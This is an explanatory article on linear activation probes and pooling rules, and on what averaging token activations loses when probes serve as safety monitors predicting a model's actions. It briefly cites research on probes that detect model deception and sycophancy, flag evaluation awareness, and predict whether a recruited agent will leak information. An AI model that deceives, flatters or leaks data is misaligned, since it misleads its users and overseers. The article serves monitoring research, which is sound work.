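# What averaged activations miss when probes predict a language model's actions

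## What do a probe and an average read from a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. To make each prediction, the network computes thousands of internal numbers. A probe is a small classifier that uses those numbers to predict some property, such as whether a conversation concerns something dangerous or whether the model is about to call a tool. Researchers first used probes to find out what a network represents and where. As *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, they have since turned probes into safety monitors, because a probe adds very little computation to a model that is already running.

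The network computes a separate set of numbers for each piece of a text. To get one verdict for the whole text, researchers often average these sets. Averaging takes little compute and often works well, but it discards a lot of information. This loss matters most when the goal is to predict what the model will do next rather than classify what it has just read.

### Tokens, layers and activations

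Before a model can process a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Inside a layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

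An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes at one token. A unit is any single component whose value a researcher records, such as a neuron, an attention head or one coordinate of the activation. Most work on probes uses the residual stream, a vector to which each layer adds its result. For a text of S tokens and a vector of D coordinates, one layer yields a table with S rows and D columns. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, took their table from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Even in the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, D is 4,096, so a conversation of 500 tokens gives about two million numbers from a single layer.

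In models that generate text, attention uses only the current and earlier tokens. The activation at token 200 therefore contains some information from the 199 tokens before it and none from the tokens after it, though it may well contain traces of what the model is going to write.

### The probe as a weighted sum

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation x by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

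$$s = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Dx_D + b$$

To find w and b, a researcher collects texts with known labels, such as dangerous or harmless, records the model's activations on them, and fits w and b so that texts with one label score high and texts with the other score low. The usual method is logistic regression, which converts the score s into a probability and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The language model's own weights don't change.

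The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers it studied, probes that had to name the object in the picture were wrong 94% of the time after the first block of layers and 31% of the time after the last. Later layers cannot add information about the picture, since they receive only what earlier layers pass on, but they make that information easier to extract with a weighted sum.

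A linear probe can fail even when the information is present, and a probe's success doesn't show that the network uses what the probe found. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) cites an experiment in which probes could decode a property that the experimenters had added at random to half of the inputs. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) also notes that a property can be decodable without being a cause of the output.

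Most studies grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a model refuses three prompts and answers two, and a probe for refusal gives the refused prompts scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and the answered ones 0.7 and 0.3. The refused prompt scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of a refused and an answered prompt, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

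AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare probes whose scores run on different scales. But a probe with a high AUROC can still work poorly as an alarm. The best design of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. In the evaluation, at a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of the low-stakes conversations, their best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes ones.

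### From many tokens to one score

The formula for s takes one activation, and a text of N tokens has N of them. Pooling is any rule that reduces the many to one. Four rules cover most of what follows:

- Mean pooling averages the activations, $\bar{x} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t x_t$, and scores the result.
- Last-token pooling scores $x_N$ and ignores the rest.
- Max pooling scores every token and keeps the highest score, $\max_t\,(w \cdot x_t + b)$.
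- Attention pooling learns a second vector q, gives token t the weight $\alpha_t = e^{q \cdot x_t} / \sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}$, and scores the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t x_t$. A probe of this kind is an attention probe.

If five tokens have scores of 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0, the mean is 1, the last-token score is 0 and the maximum is 5. An attention probe produces a score between 0 and 5, depending on the weight it has learned to give the third token. Averaging dilutes the third token's score from 5 to 1, and the mean would be the same if the 5 were at any other position.

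Given the same weights, a linear probe returns the same number whether one averages the activations and then scores the average or scores each token and then averages the scores, because $w \cdot \bar{x} + b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t (w \cdot x_t + b)$. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) average the activations first in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, while Bajwa and Poesio (2026) score each token first in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

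The final token's activation already contains information from the tokens before it, so last-token pooling discards less than it seems to. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) tried to predict the average activation of a model's answer from its activations on the prompt. With 500,000 training prompts, a linear map from the last prompt token's activation explained 78% of the variance on held-out prompts, compared with 73% for a linear map from the average activation over the whole prompt.

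Researchers also choose which tokens to average, and this choice is less visible because two studies can both report "mean pooling" while averaging over quite different tokens. Bajwa and Poesio restrict each probe to the tokens where they expect the behaviour to show. In their published examples, this leaves 7 of 56 tokens for deception and 12 or 14 of about 85 for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. For high-stakes conversations, they removed the formatting markers that separate the speakers' turns, because these were identical in both classes, made up 53% of the tokens in a training text and weakened the pooled signal.

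### Averages over tokens, over units and over examples

Mean pooling averages over the tokens of one text and keeps the coordinates separate, so the result still has D numbers. An average over units combines the coordinates instead, for instance into the mean activity of a group of neurons at one moment. Information loss from this second kind of average is an old problem in brain imaging, the field where the idea of probing originated.

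Functional MRI estimates blood flow in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. The traditional analysis looked for voxels that responded to a condition and averaged over them. In *Beyond mind-reading* (2006), Norman, Polyn and colleagues reviewed an alternative that trains a classifier on the whole pattern of voxels. They noted that averaging reduces noise but leaves out voxels with weak responses and blurs fine patterns that might distinguish two conditions.

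Their clearest case is an experiment by Kamitani and Tong, who showed people striped patterns at eight different angles. In early visual cortex, the cells that respond most to each angle recur about every millimetre. A voxel was three millimetres wide, so each one contained cells for all the angles, but slightly more for some than for others. A linear classifier combined these small biases across 400 voxels, and for the subject whose results the review shows, most of its predictions matched the exact angle. Haxby and colleagues had earlier found that they could still identify the kind of object a person was viewing after excluding the voxels that responded most strongly to that kind.

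Ivanova and colleagues trace the probing of artificial networks to this research. Several groups, including Alain and Bengio, applied the idea to these networks in 2016.

Most of the classifiers in the brain studies were linear. A linear probe can read a "multi-unit pattern" because it weights thousands of units at once. Suppose two units take the values (1, −1) in one class and (−1, 1) in the other. Their average is 0 in both classes, so averaging over the units loses the pattern, but a linear probe with weights (1, −1) easily separates the classes, with scores of 2 and −2.

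Norman and colleagues state a limit that applies to linear probes, which is that a linear classifier beats chance only if some voxels are individually sensitive to the distinction. Suppose the label is positive when exactly one of two units is on, and all four combinations are equally common. Each unit is then on in half of the positive cases and half of the negative ones, and every weighted sum of the two has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A classifier that can respond to combinations separates the cases perfectly. A pattern across units has to be of roughly this sort for a linear probe to miss it.

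The remaining average runs over examples. Instead of fitting weights by logistic regression, one can take the mean activation of all positive texts, subtract the mean of all negative texts and use the difference as the weight vector:

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

If the texts come in matched pairs, taking the difference of means cancels whatever the two texts in each pair share. The result is still a linear probe that scores each new text separately, so averaging over examples does not by itself remove variation within a text. But the difference of means ignores how noisy each unit is. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression detected deception and high stakes better than the difference of means did, but detected sycophancy less well.

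One study can use two of these averages. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which looks for signs that a model represents being tested, builds its direction by averaging over 16 pairs of example prompts. It then applies that direction to the last token of a new prompt. For one model, it also applies the direction to all of the prompt's tokens, which is the only step that uses mean pooling.

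### What the label names

A probe's arithmetic is the same whatever its labels mean, but the conclusions one can draw from it depend almost entirely on that meaning. A label can name a property of the input, a property of the text so far, or something the model will output later. A probe can be action-predictive only if it has the last kind of label. Action-predictive means that the probe carries information about what the model will output or do later, beyond what the input already reveals.

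The label "high stakes" describes the input text. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10 and discarded those with ambiguous, middling scores. Anyone could rate the texts this way without running the model under study. A perfect probe for high stakes would show that the model represents the stakes of a situation, but it wouldn't show how the model then acts.

In Bajwa and Poesio's data, sycophancy is a property of text that has already been written. In one example, a professor of geography claims that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply either agrees or names Kyrgyzstan. The dataset supplies both replies, and the probe works on the reply's tokens.

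Their deception data are harder to classify. The model processes an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, followed by the same true statement with its last five words cut off. These pairs are meant to capture an intent to deceive, and they may do so, but the label records only the instruction. When assigning labels, nobody checked how the model would have finished the statement.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes to predict a model's later output from the activations of the prompt alone, using labels taken from the model's full responses. From the last prompt token, at layer 18 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the probes predicted which answer the model would choose after written reasoning, whether it would decline to answer, and whether it would keep to a required format. The probes output a prediction only when their confidence was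 high. Their predictions about declining were right more than 90% of the time, but they covered just over 15% of the questions in one set and 83% in another, and accuracy fell somewhat as responses grew longer.

Other work uses the same kind of label at other scales. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) predicts, before a model's visible reasoning starts, whether the model will call a tool. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) predicts the token a model will generate k positions later, and compares the probe with a baseline that uses only token frequencies.

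An action-predictive probe needs a label of this kind, but the label is not enough. Ashok and May's probes were confident 83% of the time on a set of malicious and harmless requests, with an instruction to refuse the malicious ones. If the model mostly followed that instruction, a probe that only recognised malicious requests would predict most refusals in this set.

Correctness is a mixed case because it depends on both the model's answer and the world. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains probes to predict success before the model writes anything. Ashok and May also worked from the prompt and report that their probes failed to identify the multiple-choice questions the model would get wrong. Sarfati and colleagues' probes, which used the model's written reasoning as well as the prompt, estimated the chance that a forecast was right considerably better than the model's stated confidence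 did.

The same division exists in brain imaging. Many of the studies that Norman and colleagues review decode what a person is looking at. In another, by Polyn and colleagues, people recalled faces, places and objects, and the brain pattern for a category began to emerge about 5.4 seconds before they named an item from it.

Chance also limits how well a probe can predict a label. Models usually pick each token at random from the probabilities they compute, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. He and Jiralerspong sampled four answers to each prompt, and any score computed from the prompt alone is the same for all four, even if only one contains the behaviour in question. A probe on the finished answer can score each answer separately, but it runs too late to predict the behaviour.

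The other is distance, or how far ahead the probe predicts. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a recruited AI agent will give in and leak information. On a Qwen model, a probe for whether the agent would leak in the current call reached an AUROC of 0.98 (95% interval 0.94 to 1.00). The same kind of probe reached 0.68 (0.60 to 0.75) when it predicted whether the agent would leak in this round or the next.

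## What can an average not show?

A well-chosen label doesn't help a probe if pooling has already removed the pattern that comes before the action. At one layer, a text of N tokens gives N vectors of D numbers each, and mean pooling reduces them to a single vector of D numbers. Any change to the activations that sums to zero over the tokens leaves the average unchanged. Such changes make up (N − 1) × D of the N × D independent ways the activations can vary, or 499 out of every 500 for a text of 500 tokens.

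Most of the variation that averaging removes probably has nothing to do with what the model does next. But a strong signal at a few tokens, the order of signals, or the way two units' activations vary together could matter.

### From activations to scores

A linear probe's score for the average activation equals the average of its scores for individual tokens. The result therefore depends on the text only through one number per token, so we can work out what averaging loses without considering the thousands of dimensions in each activation.

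The equality fails if one converts each token's score into a probability before averaging. Take three tokens with scores of 6, 0 and 0. Their average is 2, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.88. Converting first gives 0.998, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.67.

### Dilution

Suppose a negative text has N token scores, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A positive text is the same except that 5 of its scores are higher by 4. Statisticians use a very similar model when they look for a few active genes or voxels among many, as in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014).

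In the positive text, the average goes up by 5 × 4 / N = 20/N. The average of N independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√N. The two classes therefore lie d = 20/√N standard deviations apart. The difference between one positive and one negative average has mean d and standard deviation √2 on this scale, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z. With 50 tokens, d is 2.83 and the AUROC is about 0.98. With 1,000 tokens, d is 0.63 and the AUROC is about 0.67. The added tokens reduce the noise in the average too, but only in proportion to √N, while the signal shrinks in proportion to N. To get back to 0.98 at 1,000 tokens, the text would need about 22 raised tokens instead of 5.

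Max pooling does much better here. The largest of 1,000 ordinary scores is typically about 3.2 and the largest of the five raised scores about 5.2, so the maximum has an AUROC of about 0.99.

The average does better than the maximum if all 1,000 scores rise by 0.1 instead. Both then rise by 0.1, but the standard deviation across texts is 0.032 for the average and about 0.35 for the maximum. The AUROC is therefore about 0.99 for the average and only about 0.58 for the maximum. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) likewise reports that, in simulations with a million counts, a test based on the maximum had hardly any power when many of the counts shifted slightly.

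*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (2010) gives a rough idea of when to pool token scores and when to take their maximum. If p^(1−α) of p items carry a signal, a test that pools all the items is close to optimal for α up to 1/2, and the maximum is optimal only for α of 3/4 or more. For 1,000 tokens, this means pooling is close to optimal when about 32 or more carry a signal, and the maximum is optimal only when about 6 or fewer do. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the theory concerns very large p and its pooled test adds up squared scores instead of plain ones. Between these limits, the paper recommends higher criticism, a statistic that tests for more high scores than chance would produce.

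Real token scores are also correlated, which changes these figures a lot. The main reason is attention, which, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, carries content from earlier tokens into later ones. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

and it no longer approaches zero as the text grows. Even for ρ = 0.1, it is 0.32 at 1,000 tokens instead of 0.032. The mean's AUROC then falls from 0.99 to 0.59 when all the tokens are higher by 0.1, and from 0.67 to 0.52 when five tokens are higher by 4. The maximum still separates the classes well in the five-token case.

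A uniform correlation is a simplification. Attention may also copy the signal from the five tokens to later ones, so it would last longer and the mean would retain more of it. The worked figures show how dilution grows with length, but they aren't enough to predict how a particular probe will perform.

### Order

Suppose a probe for refusal gives four tokens the scores 0, 0, 1, 1 in one text and 1, 1, 0, 0 in another. The model seems to be moving towards refusing in the first text and away from it in the second, but the scores have the same mean (0.5), variance (0.25) and maximum (1) in both.

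No pooling rule that ignores position can distinguish the two texts, because they contain the same activations in a different order. Attention pooling in its basic form has this limit because each token's weight depends only on its activation. If the tokens change places, their weights move with them and the weighted average stays the same. Last-token pooling does distinguish the two texts, with scores of 1 and 0, but it can't distinguish 0, 0, 1, 1 from 1, 1, 1, 1, because both end in 1.

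The averaging causes this loss, not the linear readout. A linear probe that skips the averaging and gives each position its own weight, say −1, −1, 1 and 1, produces weighted sums of 2 and −2. But such a probe is hard to use in practice because it needs the third position, for example, to mean roughly the same thing in every text, and real conversations differ in length and layout.

### Two units that vary together

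Now let two units take only the values +1 and −1. In class A they always have the same value, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and in class B they always have opposite values. If both values are equally common, each unit has a mean of 0 in both classes. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) pattern, whose classes a linear classifier of voxels cannot separate.

The effect of averaging on the pattern depends on where the variation happens. If the units flip from token to token within a text and take each value equally often, the average activation is (0, 0) in both classes, so no classifier, however flexible, can use it to separate them. The product of the two units still averages +1 in class A and −1 in class B, so a covariance probe, which measures how pairs of coordinates vary together across tokens, would work. A linear probe with max pooling would also work. With weights (1, 1), tokens score 2 or −2 in class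 A and 0 in class B, so the maximum is 2 in class A and 0 in class B.

If every token in a text instead has the same combination, averaging loses nothing, because the average of a text full of (1, 1) is still (1, 1). A linear probe still fails, just as badly as it would on a one-token text. Its scores are w₁ + w₂ and −(w₁ + w₂), plus b, in class A, and w₁ − w₂ and −(w₁ − w₂), plus b, in class B. Both sets are symmetric around b, so the AUROC is 0.5 for any weights. The failure here comes entirely from the linear readout, and a classifier that can multiply the two coordinates can separate the classes even from the averaged activation. This is also the simplest case of synergy, in which units jointly carry information that none carries alone.

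A network can compute the XOR of two units in a form that a linear probe can read and that an average over tokens preserves. Suppose the units x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1, and the next layer has one neuron that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) and another that computes max(0, −x₁ − x₂). The outputs of these neurons sum to 2 when x₁ and x₂ agree and to 0 when they disagree.

The evidence that language models do this is mixed. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites Marks's observation that models commonly have directions from which a linear probe can read the XOR of two features. In the paper's toy network, weighted sums could recover both a plain input feature and the XOR of two features, but the largest weight for the XOR was about 13.3, compared with 4 for the plain feature. Researchers usually penalise large weights when training a probe, which favours the plain feature.

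In the forum discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one commenter tried to reproduce Marks's result with a different model and different features. The probes were more than 90% accurate on each feature and at most 75% accurate on the XOR. A probe that detects "at least one of the two" is right in three of the four combinations, so 75% is no evidence for the XOR. The commenter described the result as low confidence. Another commenter suggested that XOR directions arise as a by-product. If a model computes one feature slightly differently when the other is present, a probe may be able to read the XOR from that small, systematic difference. If so, the XOR signal should be real but faint.

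### What later activations already contain

Attention carries information forward, so a late activation may already summarise an earlier pattern. This is probably the best reason not to worry too much about the average.

Information about order could survive averaging if a later layer compares each token with earlier ones. Suppose a coordinate in that layer equals 1 wherever an earlier token scored higher than the present one, and 0 elsewhere. For a text with scores 1, 1, 0, 0, the coordinate is 0, 0, 1, 1, and its average is 0.5. For a text with scores 0, 0, 1, 1, the coordinate is 0 throughout, so its average is 0. A linear probe on the mean activation can therefore tell the two orders apart.

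In principle, the activations contain everything about the input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, different texts almost surely produce different activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says the conditions hold for GPT-2, so each table of activations comes from exactly one text. But this doesn't help a linear probe much. The first paper's method recovers the text one token at a time. Given the tokens found so far, it tries candidates from the vocabulary until one reproduces the activation observed at the next position. This requires a separate activation for each position, and averaging merges them. It also requires a search, while a linear probe only computes a weighted sum.

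Direct tests of linear recovery are more informative. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, each with 20 possible values. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a running activation forward. Linear probes then predicted the number at each position from the final activation alone. For the simplest type of network, the probes were right at least 99.7% of the time at every position. So one activation can hold both the tokens and their order in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

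A probe can miss information that an activation contains. In a GRU, a type of recurrent network, trained to reverse sequences of numbers, the probe for the first number was right only 59% of the time. The GRU still reversed every test sequence correctly, so the number must have been in the activation in a form the probe couldn't reliably read.

Zhang and McCoy also examined three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations that could each be subject or object, and took the last layer's activation at the full stop. Linear probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. Since "the chef will see the actor" contains the same words, a probe that identifies the subject must be using information about word order. But all the sentences followed one short template, so it's unclear how far this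 extends to a long conversation.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on single activations of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which were processing ordinary text. The probes predicted the current token, the next one and each of the three before it. At the last token of a name or of a word made of several tokens, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. For example, at "Wars" in "Star Wars", a probe may no longer identify "Star". The researchers suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens as it forms a representation of the whole name.

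This makes exact wording hard to recover, but it may matter less for predicting actions, where a phrase's meaning is presumably more useful than its spelling. A probe's success depends on whether the model keeps the particular order or combination that precedes the action. Training probably favours keeping whatever helps predict later tokens, so the counterargument is plausible for many behaviours. But if the summary appears only at the full stop, averaging still dilutes it like any other signal at a single token.

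### How much an average loses in text encoders

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured one of these losses in text encoders, models that turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison. They asked how often two texts have similar average activations although their activations vary in different ways around the average. Their measure of this collapse is

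$$\text{collapse} = (1 - d_{\text{mean}}) \times d_{\text{covariance}}$$

The term d_mean is a quarter of the squared distance between the two texts' averages, after each text is scaled so that its average has length 1. The other term, d_covariance, is a scaled distance between the two covariance matrices, which describe how the coordinates vary together across the tokens. Both distances range from 0 to 1. The product is high only when the averages are close and the covariances differ.

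Researchers formed all 499,500 possible pairs from 1,000 random Wikipedia texts and calculated the mean collapse for 12 encoders. Four were general pretrained models, called backbones. The other eight were versions of these adapted for comparing texts by contrastive fine-tuning, which trains the vectors of related texts to lie close together and those of unrelated texts to lie apart. BERT, one of the backbones, had a mean collapse of 0.396, while GTE, a fine-tuned version of BERT, had a mean of 0.018. For one pair of unrelated sentences, about Virginia Woolf and a Canadian named Ghiz, the collapse was 0.618 in BERT and 0.024 in GTE.

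| Backbone | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.396 | 0.193 (SimCSE), 0.029 (E5), 0.018 (GTE) |
| MiniLM | 0.242 | 0.313 (all-MiniLM-L12-v2), 0.099 (E5), 0.055 (GTE) |
| MPNet | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| nomic-bert | 0.139 | 0.122 |

Fine-tuning reduced the collapse in seven of the eight cases. The exception was all-MiniLM-L12-v2, where the collapse rose from 0.242 to 0.313. On passages from MS MARCO, a search dataset, the collapse was again higher in this model than in its backbone, and fine-tuning also raised it in the nomic model, from 0.110 to 0.133.

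Hara and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning draws the tokens of a text closer to their average. Contrastive training affects single tokens only through the average, so it favors making every token resemble the whole. When the tokens lie close together, both covariances are small, so the distance between the covariances must also be small. A low value could therefore mean either that fine-tuning moved useful information from the spread into the average or that it left less spread to lose.

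Across the 12 models, encoders with less collapse also tended to do better on a benchmark of 41 tasks (rank correlation −0.678). This is weak support for the first reading, because the models are few, several share a backbone, and fine-tuning could improve the benchmark scores for other reasons.

These results do not apply directly to probes on a language model. The 12 models are text encoders, which don't generate text, and Hara and colleagues did not try to predict any model's output. A generative model is trained to predict the next token, and that training does not reward a useful average. The backbones, at 0.117 to 0.396, may therefore be a better guide than the fine-tuned encoders, but these data can't confirm that. The measure also ignores order, so two texts with the same activations in a different sequence have a collapse of exactly 0.

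## How can one test for structure that an average misses?

With a real model, nobody knows in advance whether the activations contain a pattern that averaging removes. A researcher usually has only a difference between two scores. Suppose a mean-pooled linear probe predicts refusals with an AUROC of 0.80, and a richer probe, given every token's activation, reaches 0.90. The extra 0.10 could come from structure that the average misses, such as token order, a brief peak or two units that vary together. It could also come from better tuning, memorised examples or text length.

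Each of the eight steps below rules out one way of misreading such a gain. The first seven need only stored activations and texts, while the last requires intervening on the model.

### 1. Tune the average as carefully as its rival

Researchers often put more work into a new probe than into its baseline, and any gain may then reflect the extra work. Both probes should have the same training texts, choice of layers and number of tuning attempts. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks for testing methods that analyse a model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering). They gave each kind of probe 50 tuning trials per task and fixed the thresholds on separate validation data before testing.

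Small test sets are a problem too. With 50 positive and 50 negative texts, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a gain of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

The baseline also has to use the right tokens, because the wrong ones can produce a result that looks like a discovery. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied how the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 represents short-term and long-term choices. They first took the activation at the last position of the formatted prompt. The token there was a newline in every prompt, so its activation could differ between prompts only through what attention had carried to it. They then used the activation at the last token of the choice instead.

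| | Trailing newline | Last token of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the steering vector | 2.62 | 30.30 |
| Accuracy of the best probe | about 93% | 99.2% |

Researchers add the steering vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in one direction. The vector is the mean difference between activations for long-term and short-term choices, and its norm is its length.

Suppose an attention probe on all tokens had been compared with a baseline probe that still read the newline. The attention probe could have gained about six points by putting nearly all its weight on the last token of the choice. Moving the baseline's reading point by a few tokens has the same effect, so the gain would not have been evidence of a pattern spread over the text.

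Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the earlier vector as essentially noise. But noise would be unlikely to give an accuracy of 93%, so the difference at the newline was probably small but consistent. The two norms also aren't strictly comparable, because activations can be larger at some tokens than at others.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which reading activations at a fixed position often captured padding or the end-of-sequence token. The solution was to locate the closing parenthesis of the answer option separately for each model. Researchers can catch most such errors by printing the token at the reading position for a dozen texts.

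### 2. Find out how much the probe can memorise

A flexible probe can score well by learning the task itself, without relying on what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Since these tags are arbitrary, a probe can only learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

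| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task, but it can also memorise nearly everything, so its advantage is not evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech in a nonlinear form. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps a probe predict their tags.

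Control tasks rule out less than people sometimes assume. A probe for dangerous requests could be highly selective even if it responds to their length instead of their danger. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) nevertheless takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Low selectivity is also ambiguous. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that looked highly selective by other measures still scored 74.48% on random tags. The proposed explanation is that the representation contains the identity of each word, which makes the random task easier for any probe.

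Probes on whole texts need a different control because each text has only one label. Rios-Sialer and colleagues permuted the labels at random, and their control probes were right about 50% of the time at every layer. This control can reveal leaks between training and test data, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity, because no probe can predict the random labels of new texts. Measuring capacity requires random labels that follow a rule the probe can memorise and reuse. For example, one could give each question a random label and test the probe on new answers to the same questions.

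When the label changes from token to token, the control labels should follow the same pattern over time. *Refit the Probe* (2026) moves each whole sequence of labels to a different text, which preserves the labels' order and their link to position. On a task about nested brackets, the control probes scored about 0.24, no better than guessing from position alone, while the real probes scored 1.00.

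### 3. Shuffle the activations across tokens

A richer probe that reads activations in sequence may do better than a mean-pooled probe because it has found a pattern in time, or because it detects a brief peak at any position. To test whether order matters, one can run the model on the original texts, store the activations, shuffle them within each text, and train and test the richer probe again. Shuffling doesn't affect the mean-pooled probe. If the richer probe's score falls from 0.90 back to 0.80, its gain came from order. If the score falls only to 0.89, almost all of the gain came from something else.

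The shuffle must apply to the stored activations, not the words, because the model would compute different activations for scrambled text. The probe should also be retrained on the shuffled sequences, since one trained on ordered sequences may fail on shuffled ones only because its training data contained none.

If a probe's gain over averaging survives shuffling the activations, the gain did not depend on token order. Order may still affect the model's computation, because each activation already contains traces of earlier tokens, which shuffling leaves intact. The test is not useful for max pooling or basic attention pooling, since both ignore position.

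A finer version shuffles tokens only within blocks of, say, ten. This destroys fast changes but keeps slow ones, so it gives a rough idea of the timescale that matters.

### 4. Shuffle each unit across examples

The next candidate is a pattern across units. To test for it, one can shuffle each unit's values among the refused prompts, using one activation vector per prompt and an independent shuffle for each unit, and then do the same among the answered prompts. This preserves each unit's distribution in each class but removes any relation between units within a class. Training and test data need separate shuffles, or values from one will end up in the other.

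In the XOR example, where the two units agree in class A and disagree in class B, the shuffle makes all four combinations equally common in both classes. The AUROC of a classifier that multiplies the two units' values falls from 1 to 0.5, so the classifier depended on how those values were paired.

Neuroscientists use a similar idea. For one of its datasets, *What does the mean mean?* builds artificial responses by drawing each neuron's value from a normal distribution with that neuron's mean and variance. This makes the neurons independent, as separately shuffling each neuron's values across trials would.

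A drop after this shuffle doesn't prove that a nonlinear probe was necessary, because linear probes also use correlations. Suppose two units each have a mean that is 1 higher in the positive class, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. If their noise has a correlation of −0.5, much of it cancels in the sum, which has an AUROC of about 0.92 before the shuffle and 0.84 after. With a correlation of +0.5, the shuffle raises the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84. It therefore makes sense to run the test on both the linear and nonlinear probes and compare the changes.

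The result also depends on the coordinates, because the same data can have a joint pattern in one set of coordinates and none in another. For example, the two XOR units can be replaced with their sum and difference, which contain the same information. In class A the sum is 2 or −2 and the difference is always 0, while in class B the sum is always 0 and the difference is 2 or −2. Shuffling the sum and difference changes nothing important, because the size of the sum alone identifies the class.

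This is a serious problem for the residual stream because later layers take weighted sums of it, so its individual coordinates have no obvious special status. Neurons are a more natural choice because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Anyone making a claim about joint patterns should therefore state which units they used and, ideally, show that the claim holds for a second set of units.

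### 5. Compare with surrogate data

The shuffle in step 4 removes pairwise correlations along with any more complex structure, so someone might report a complex pattern when pairwise correlations explain the result. Surrogate data help distinguish the two. These are artificial activations with the same means and covariances as the real ones, but otherwise as random as possible.

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed this approach for recordings of many neurons at once. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* motivates it by noting that an analyst can find many specific patterns by chance in data with so many dimensions. The surrogates show how strong a pattern would be if the data had only these simpler features. *Distributed coding of duration in rodent prefrontal cortex during time reproduction* uses them to test whether a population of neurons contributes anything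 collectively beyond its pooled single neurons, which is very close to the question here.

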